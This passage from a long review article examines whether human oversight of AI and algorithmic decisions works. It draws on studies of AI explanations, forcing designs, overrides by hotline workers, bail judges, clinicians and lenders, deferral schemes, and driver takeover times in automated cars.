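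The full display, with separate verdicts and explanations, raised adherence to correct advice by 9.6 points over the plain verdict and cut corrective overrides by 8.4 points. This is close to what would happen if people agreed with the model more often regardless of its advice. If those rates held for a less accurate model, the full display would make decisions worse once the model was right less than about 47% of the time. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict, better than any of the four groups did. They overrode 30.5% of verdicts, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

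Showing participants separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications did not increase corrective overrides, although disagreement between the two was supposed to warn buyers to look harder. Corrective overrides stayed at about 46% when participants were shown that the verdicts disagreed, and fell from 37.5% to 25.0% when they were shown that the verdicts agreed. Agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, because both verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

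Participants were not at fault for ignoring the disagreement, because Mishra and colleagues had made sure that it carried no information either. In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors. The team suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the model's reliability, but has not tested this.

### Do people read and understand explanations?

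The used-car study doesn't show which step of the argument failed, but other experiments have looked at single steps. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare styles of explanation and found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. Participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 participants.

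In one task the researchers hid an instruction inside the explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong option. Among participants shown the instruction, 87% missed it. This was a harsh test, because the task was the easiest one and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Some people may also have read the instruction and ignored it as a glitch. But the timings also suggest that people paid little attention to the explanations. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the final choice, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

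That is a sensible way to ration attention, but when a person and a model make the same mistake, the person has no reason to read the explanation that might reveal it.

Reading an explanation is not enough, either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 people's understanding with a task where general knowledge didn't help. Participants saw a wiggly line and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. The AI looked at one stretch of the line and chose A for a peak and B for a valley. Shading on the line showed which stretch mattered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

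With fully accurate shading, participants predicted the AI's choice 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some did very well and others stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group could name the pattern afterwards. When the researchers shifted the shading to cover only 70% of the right stretch, predictions were right 54% of the time. At 85% coverage the figure was 62.5%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from the result with fully accurate shading. Real users have background knowledge that these participants lacked, which should help them, but they rarely get 20 practice rounds with the answers.

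### Clinicians and biased models

The most direct medical test is a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked on two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. Half the clinicians also got explanations based on the chest X-ray.

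| Condition | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

A biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than a normal one raised it. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but that could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Explanations may therefore still have a worthwhile benefit, but clinicians who saw them alongside the biased model were still much less accurate than clinicians who had no AI. Jabbour commented that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

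Explanations gave little extra help to specialists reading scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

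### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

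*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a running version of the earlier analysis by the same researchers, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The overall pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. However, explanations are now associated with larger gains over people alone.

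This result may be good news for explanations, but persuasion would produce it too. If a model is better than its users, anything that gets them to follow it more often raises their scores, as in the used-car experiment. If explanations helped people catch the model's errors, a person and a model together should more often beat the better of the two working alone. The analysis reports no link between explanations and that outcome, although far fewer experiments measured it. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their comparisons between kinds of study do not establish causes. Neither analysis counts corrective overrides separately.

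### When explanations do help

Explanations seem to help most when checking them takes less work than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only under that condition. The two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this pattern. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In both tasks, people can check an answer quickly once they see the relevant part. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one.

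By this standard, an explanation's usefulness depends on its content. If a sepsis score has jumped because of a recorded temperature of 41°C, a nurse can take the temperature again in a minute, and if the reading was a typing error, the override is easy to justify. If the score has risen because of a combination of age, heart rate and a dozen blood results, the only way to check it is to assess the patient, which is the job the model was supposed to help with. The used-car explanations were of this less helpful sort, because they gave reasons for a verdict but no reasoning from the photographs could establish what the car was worth.

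Giving people the evidence itself is another way to make checking easier. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), participants could open the material behind an AI's verdict, and they relied on it whatever else they were shown. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. So a fluent explanation can replace some of the checking it is supposed to support. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, but people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or came with self-contradictory explanations.

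Explanations can sometimes lead people to a better answer even when the model is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. When both their own answer and the AI's were wrong, seeing the AI's reasoning led them to the right one. This is a point in favour of explanations, because overriding a model is little use if the person replaces its wrong answer with another wrong answer.

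Expertise ought to matter, since an expert is better placed to spot a bad reason. The 2024 meta-analysis supports part of this. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, and where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
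|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This shows that experts are better at overriding, but not that explanations help them do it, and the explanations given to the neurosurgeons barely helped them. Explanations may do novices more harm. Among Spillner and colleagues' participants with no experience of AI, 73% abandoned a correct first answer after reading a written explanation from an AI that disagreed with it, and 77% abandoned an incorrect one, so the explanations were about as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

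### Arguments for and against

An interface can give arguments for and against several answers instead of justifying one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment on reporting illegal posts. The 450 participants saw a mock social media feed with two illegal posts and had to choose which provision of German criminal law each one broke. A third had no AI help, a third got one suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third got arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Everyone with AI help got correct help on one post and incorrect help on the other.

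When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people with the for-and-against display chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of people with the single suggestion. They did better even though the display's arguments still leaned towards the wrong provision. The advantage was largest when the wrong provision was plausible, such as incitement instead of hate speech, and smaller when it was irrelevant and people could dismiss it anyway.

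When the AI was right, people were right slightly more often with the single suggestion than with the for-and-against display (86.7% against 82.0%), though the gap could be chance. The single suggestion was also faster, with a median time of 204 seconds against 236. If the accuracy gap is real, the for-and-against display gives more right answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would be right about 85% of the time with the single suggestion and 82% with the for-and-against display, but they would let through twice as many of the AI's errors with the single suggestion. An organisation that chose its interface by average accuracy, using data from a period when the model was working well, would therefore pick the single suggestion, even though people catch fewer of the model's errors with it.

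The for-and-against display both added arguments and removed the preselected answer, and the removal may explain much of its effect. The arguments did not improve the reasons participants wrote for their reports. Independent raters scored those reasons about the same in all three groups.

### Making people decide first, or wait

Other designs keep the explanation the same but change when people see it. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, after the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that doctors use to interrupt snap judgements. In the classic test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first and could then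 revise it, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

Together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the explanation at once, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so in a hospital such a design would probably help the most careful staff most.

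The effect does not hold everywhere. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, where three forcing designs failed to reduce how much the AI's recommendations influenced people. In the student drop-out study, people who decided first still switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and only 48% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. People who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up, so a design meant to stop people trusting the AI too much may also make them trust it too little.

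Gentler nudges have a similar problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person trial of a standing disclaimer, highlighting of the AI's lowest-confidence words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some groups, people became more confident after following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice.

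Delays take up staff time as well as reducing goodwill. For 250 sepsis flags a day, about the number that Mass General Brigham's threshold produced, a 30-second wait would add roughly two hours of work a day, which is manageable across nine hospitals. But waiting and deciding first both work only when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Someone who supervises thousands of automatic decisions never makes a first choice on most of them.

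### Giving people control, and telling them the results

Letting people make small changes to a model's predictions may be an alternative to explaining the model better. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals for money, with a model that was off by 80 bikes on average. Showing people graphs of exactly how the model used each input did not significantly change how many chose to use it. More people chose it when they could adjust its predictions, even by no more than 50 bikes. Most of these adjustments made the predictions worse, but 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. People who can correct an output a little may have less reason to reject the model altogether, although a limit of 50 bikes would not be enough to fix a prediction that was off by 300.

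People may learn more from finding out whether a model was right than from explanations of its outputs. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told the right answer after every question adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy within a few rounds. They learned how good the model was overall, which is more useful for deciding whether to keep a model in service than for spotting a single bad output. Such prompt, clear feedback is probably rare in practice, according to the paper. Even where outcomes come late, as with sepsis, a ward could tell its staff each month how many of the outputs they overrode had turned out to be wrong.

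## When people override a model, are they usually right?

In the used-car experiment, about two-thirds of the overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The participants were not professionals, whereas people who override a model at work usually have training and often have information that the model lacks. Field studies of such people have mixed results. Staff on a child-welfare hotline made up for a faulty risk score, while most bail judges in one American city did worse than the model they were overriding.

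### A faulty score on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. Two models estimate each child's chance of being removed from the home and of being reported again, and the worker sees the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

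The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had been calculating scores from incorrect inputs. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Nobody could ethically have given workers wrong scores as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw and the worker's decision. If workers had just followed the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

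Workers did not simply follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After a social worker's visit, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers also investigated the highest-risk cases about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

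This is good evidence that people can make up for a failing model, because trained staff were deciding real cases and a visit to the family provided a check. It doesn't show that they noticed the failure, which continued while they corrected individual outputs. A worker who heard an alarming call and read the family's file could order an investigation without suspecting that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they didn't.

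The workers had also kept using the tool. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same main title, compared 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from after. Workers investigated 77% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the other cases, down from 61%.

According to the longer paper, the fault didn't affect families at random. Families with understated scores seem to have been at higher risk than other families with the same correct score, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the cases rather than the workers' judgement. There is also much less evidence on overstated scores. Workers investigated 66% of flagged cases and 57% of those with a mistaken flag, but the longer paper found only 41 mistaken flags, too few to tell those rates apart. If anything, mistaken flags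 seem to have led workers to open investigations that resulted in services less often. That would be automation bias, in cases where an override required a supervisor's approval.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk model

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decide whether defendants go free before trial. The law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. A model scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for defendants with the top score for new crime, about 16% of cases. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

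It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues worked around it by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges at random to the cases in a given shift, so that every judge saw a similar mix of defendants.

1. They took a group of defendants, such as everyone the model recommended releasing. For each judge, they worked out the share of the group that the judge released and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
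2. They drew a line through the 62 results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimated how much misconduct there would be if the whole group went free, which for this group was 13.8%.
3. They repeated this for other cut-offs on the risk score, which gave the misconduct rate the model would produce at any release rate.
4. They compared each judge with the model at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse merely for being lenient.

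About 90% of the judges released defendants who had a higher rate of misconduct than those the model would have released. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though that figure is less certain.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. So only about 9% of the people the judges detained would have committed misconduct, compared with about 19% of the people the model would have detained. Both figures are rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change them a lot, but they show how judges can do worse than chance.

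The conclusion depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed only that all or none of the detained defendants would have offended, the share of judges doing worse than the model could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious extrapolation, only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, still put the share at 87% or more. The result also held when they weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious crimes.

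### What the better judges did

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the model. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify these judges individually, so they compared a group of likely better judges with the rest. The two groups overrode the model about equally often and used the information in its score in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used information that the model lacked.

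The weaker judges were more likely than the better judges to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong sign of risk. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose file noted an aggravating factor, although both of these predicted misconduct. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

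The better judges also relied less on cash bail and more on conditions such as supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

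In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge made better bail decisions than a different risk tool would have made alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge saw the tool's recommendations in a random selection of hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's in 30% of cases without its advice and in about 25% with it, but seeing the advice did not make them more accurate. Following the tool every time would have been worse largely because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

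The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the Wisconsin comparison, an overly strict threshold counts as the tool's mistake, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removes the threshold's effect. A judge can be right to reject a tool's strictness and still be worse than the tool at ranking defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial also tested only one judge against one tool, and that judge may have resembled the better tenth of judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied.

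### Doctors and lenders

Some clinical evidence is closer to the bail result. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| Clinicians | Initial disagreements | AI's advice rejected | Right after rejecting it |
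|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 26 | 42% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 | 47% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 | 17% |
| All | 499 | 104 | 32% |

When clinicians accepted the advice, they were right 96% of the time. Accepting it in the other 104 cases might not have worked as well, since those were probably harder and the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases the clinicians got wrong. Still, even the professors were wrong more often than right when they rejected the advice. The test used stored images, so the clinicians could not examine or question a patient.

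Human judgement looks more useful in lending, where people can ask questions. LendingClub, an American online lender, picks some borrowers at random for a human check. *Second Opinions* compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that the reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted defaults that the model had not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered more soft information, which doesn't appear in a credit file.

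ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which evaluators made worse lending decisions when they disagreed with the model too often. They did best when they overrode it mainly where its stated reasons contradicted one another, and those who could see the reasons were better at finding the contradictions. Unlike most of the laboratory studies of explanations, this experiment found that explanations helped people choose what to override.

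### Why some overrides work

The most important difference between the hotline and the bail court is probably the kind of error the model made. The hotline's scores were wrong because data was missing, and anyone who opened the family's file could see that data. The bail model made ordinary forecasting errors, and no file can show whether a defendant will turn up in court next month. The hotline study therefore suggests that people can compensate for a malfunction, while the bail study suggests that they seldom forecast better than a working model. The hotline result matters more for a safeguard against failure, but it comes from a single fault in one county.

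Hotline staff also had the call, the county's records and time to read them. They had learned the job before the tool existed. The bail judges generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained information the model didn't use, but that information misled most of the judges.

Uneven feedback may explain why the judges did not learn better. They may hear about it, possibly on the news, when they wrongly release someone, but they get no sign of the mistake when they detain someone needlessly. A habit such as distrusting out-of-state addresses can therefore last a whole career.

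People also consider how an override could affect them personally. Albright, an economist, studied bail decisions in which judges received a model's recommendations in only some cases. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake that a model has endorsed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

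*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool for immigration officers that stopped recommending release in 2017. After that, officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

### Trusting a model too much or too little

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the model did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Hotline workers avoided many errors of omission but may have made some errors of commission when a flag was wrong. Drivers who rely too much on a car's automation are prone to errors of omission.

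Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop following a model after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is still more accurate than the person using it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person 80%. If the person drops the model after one mistake, they will make, on average, ten more errors in every hundred decisions. Dropping it is sensible if the mistake came from a fault that will recur, but people can rarely tell that from a single error. A monitor that counts errors over many cases gives better evidence.

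People sometimes override correct advice and sometimes let poor advice stand. In a video trial described in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for cancer-related changes in the gullet disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring a model intervened least on its least accurate recommendations. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on judges and found little evidence of over-reliance. Judges often overrode recommendations, and in one study the recommendations lost influence over time.

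Whether people correct an error also depends on its direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences, and to discount those that were too harsh.

### Can anyone do the job of overseer?

In a 2022 article on 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that such rules can do harm. The policies allow agencies to use a risky tool if a person oversees it. But research suggests that people cannot reliably tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones, so the oversight provides little protection. It also makes the tool look safe and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to someone else. Green concluded that an agency should first have to show that the tool is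 suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the agency's justification.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. They say that official frameworks list what overseers must do but rarely address whether anyone can do it. People who approve action after action start to rubber-stamp them, and they lose the skills they need for checking as the software does more of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an "irony of automation" in 1983. It is a reason to doubt that hotline workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well as their predecessors.

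One reply to Green is to design the job better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people pause at important points, staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue, and practice to maintain skills. The hotline is encouraging because its staff could check the facts independently and had time to do so. But no one varied those conditions, so it is unclear which mattered.

Another option is to test the overseers, for example by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many they catch. This would supply the evidence Green asks for. Testing works better for groups than for individuals. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, but its estimates were too imprecise to grade each judge reliably. Some of the skill did last, since a judge's record in the first half of the period helped predict their record in the second.

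A third reply is that a committee can watch the model's overall results, as at Michigan, and change the threshold or withdraw the model, rather than anyone trying to catch every wrong output. The person handling each case then has less to do, but this doesn't protect the patients or families affected before the committee acts. It is also close to Green's proposal, so making this reply means conceding much of his point.

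Green's argument is strongest for models that forecast behaviour, where the overseer usually cannot tell that an output is wrong. It is weaker where the overseer can check the facts independently, as on the hotline.

### Who gets the blame?

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in 2019 that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the crew had to take over suddenly from the autopilot.

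A hotline worker who decides not to investigate a flagged case has to take the disagreement to a supervisor. If the child is later harmed, the override is much easier to find than the many mistakes that led to the score. A worker who follows a wrong flag runs much less risk of blame. Citigroup's trader did have real control and dismissed the warnings that appeared, but a broken price feed had disabled the one most likely to help.

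De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But fear of blame can also make people follow the model, as the judges seem to have done before elections. It would probably help to ask whether a person's decision was reasonable given what they could see, both when they override the model and when they accept a bad output.

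### Letting a system choose who decides

Instead of asking a person to check everything, an organisation can divide the cases. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, distinguish human oversight, where a person accepts or rejects each output, from systems in which either the model or the person decides a given case. The COMPOSER sepsis model, which returns "indeterminate" for unfamiliar patients, takes a step in this direction, but it considers only whether the model is out of its depth. Learning to defer also estimates how well the person would do. A simple version sends a case *x* to the person when

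*e*(person, *x*) + *c* < *e*(model, *x*)

where *e* is the expected error and *c* is the cost of the person's time, in the same units.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. The model is wrong in 10% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, and the person is wrong in 15% and 30%. The model alone would make 16 errors and the person alone 18. If the model handles the routine cases and the person the unusual ones, they make 14. But if the person is wrong in 45% of unusual cases, giving those cases to the person raises the total from 16 to 17, even though the model is less accurate on them than on routine ones.

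The method needs good estimates of the person's errors, which the selective labels problem makes hard to get. It can also fail when the model does. On the Allegheny hotline, a router given the same false zeros might have judged a dangerous case to be routine and kept it from the worker who would have caught it. A person who sees only unusual cases may also become worse at recognizing normal ones.

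*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reports that earlier systems, which let AI clear mammograms it considered normal, could save radiologists a lot of work but might miss an unacceptable number of cancers. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests a less drastic approach, in which a second model hides predictions that are likely to be poor, so the clinician decides without them. The study simulated the clinicians' decisions, so how real clinicians would respond is unknown.

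### What override logs can teach

A log of overrides can show where people and a model disagree. A sudden rise in overrides for one type of case may be a sign of a fault, and people's written reasons may point to an input the model lacks. If someone in Allegheny County had looked into why workers were investigating so many families with low scores, they might have found the false zeros sooner.

The log can't show whether the overrides were right, partly because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone sees. People also sometimes override a model without thinking it is wrong. For example, a hotline worker may accept a score but decline to investigate because a colleague visited the family last week. The log's biggest gap is that it has no entry for a wrong output that everybody accepted.

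Filling these gaps requires deliberate comparison. The bail study used the random assignment of judges, the Wisconsin trial randomised who received advice, and LendingClub chose borrowers for review at random. A hospital or agency could more simply draw a random sample of cases, including those where staff agreed with the model, and have a second person decide them without seeing its output. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 accepted outputs should include about ten wrong ones.

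## How long does a driver need to take back control?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could read a family's file before they disagreed with a score, but a driver whose car hands back control on a motorway may have only a few seconds, perhaps after half an hour of reading a newspaper. The time a driver needs depends partly on what the car has allowed them to do while it was driving. Engineers therefore classify driving automation by who watches the road and who serves as the fallback, usually on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers.

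| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, at any moment |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself in set conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4, high automation | Drives itself in set conditions | Car | Car |
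| 5, full automation | Drives itself everywhere | Car | Car |

Under partial automation, the driver must monitor the driving and take over when needed, and may have to notice trouble without any signal from the car. Under conditional automation, the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. The request warns that the automation is about to meet something it can't handle. The cause may be on the road, such as a crash ahead or missing lane markings.

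The time budget runs from the takeover request to when the automation can no longer handle the situation. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. The driver has to understand the situation and choose a response within the takeover time, then complete the manoeuvre within the rest of the budget.

### Hands on the wheel and knowing what is going on

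Researchers have not always measured takeover time to the same endpoint. Some stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, count only deliberate inputs, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They cite two studies in which the time to get hands and feet into position, a nearly reflexive movement, hardly changed from one situation to another.

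Working out what to do is the slower part of taking back control. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked up and switched modes sooner. Drivers made their first deliberate input later when they had little mental capacity to spare.

Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver understands the scene. Someone can brake hard within two seconds without knowing whether a lorry is close behind. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control of the car, many times longer than a typical takeover time.

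### How the experiments work

Many later studies follow the pattern of an experiment in *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving driving simulator and told them that the automated system was flawless and that they needn't watch the road unless it alerted them to do so. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, overtaking slower traffic, while the participants did a visual task on a tablet.

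After about 14 minutes on average, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash in the right-hand lane. At the same moment, the participant's car sounded a tone and lit an icon. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck and half had 7. A smaller group drove the same road by hand and got no warning sound.

| Average per group | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
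|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers with two extra seconds started about 0.8 seconds later and took about 1.2 seconds longer over the manoeuvre. The group with 5 seconds reacted faster but worse. Two of them swerved onto the hard shoulder, and some came to a full stop unnecessarily. Only a minority in each group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, so the study did not show what would have happened with a car in the blind spot.

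Drivers returning from the tablet with 7 seconds left also handled the car about twice as roughly as people driving by hand with 5 seconds, so the extra two seconds didn't make up for having looked away from the road. The groups were small, though, with 5 to 15 people in each after exclusions, and the difference in roughness between the two automated groups could be due to chance.

Later experiments vary more conditions at once. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft combined three traffic densities with three side-task conditions, so each participant took over nine times. Each request came at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, to keep participants from predicting it. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that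 gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the car reached roadworks.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied calm handovers, such as those at a planned motorway exit. They asked 26 drivers either to monitor the system or to read a newspaper, and then to resume control when the car prompted them. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those reading the newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's press release, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), urges designers to plan for that range and not only for the average.

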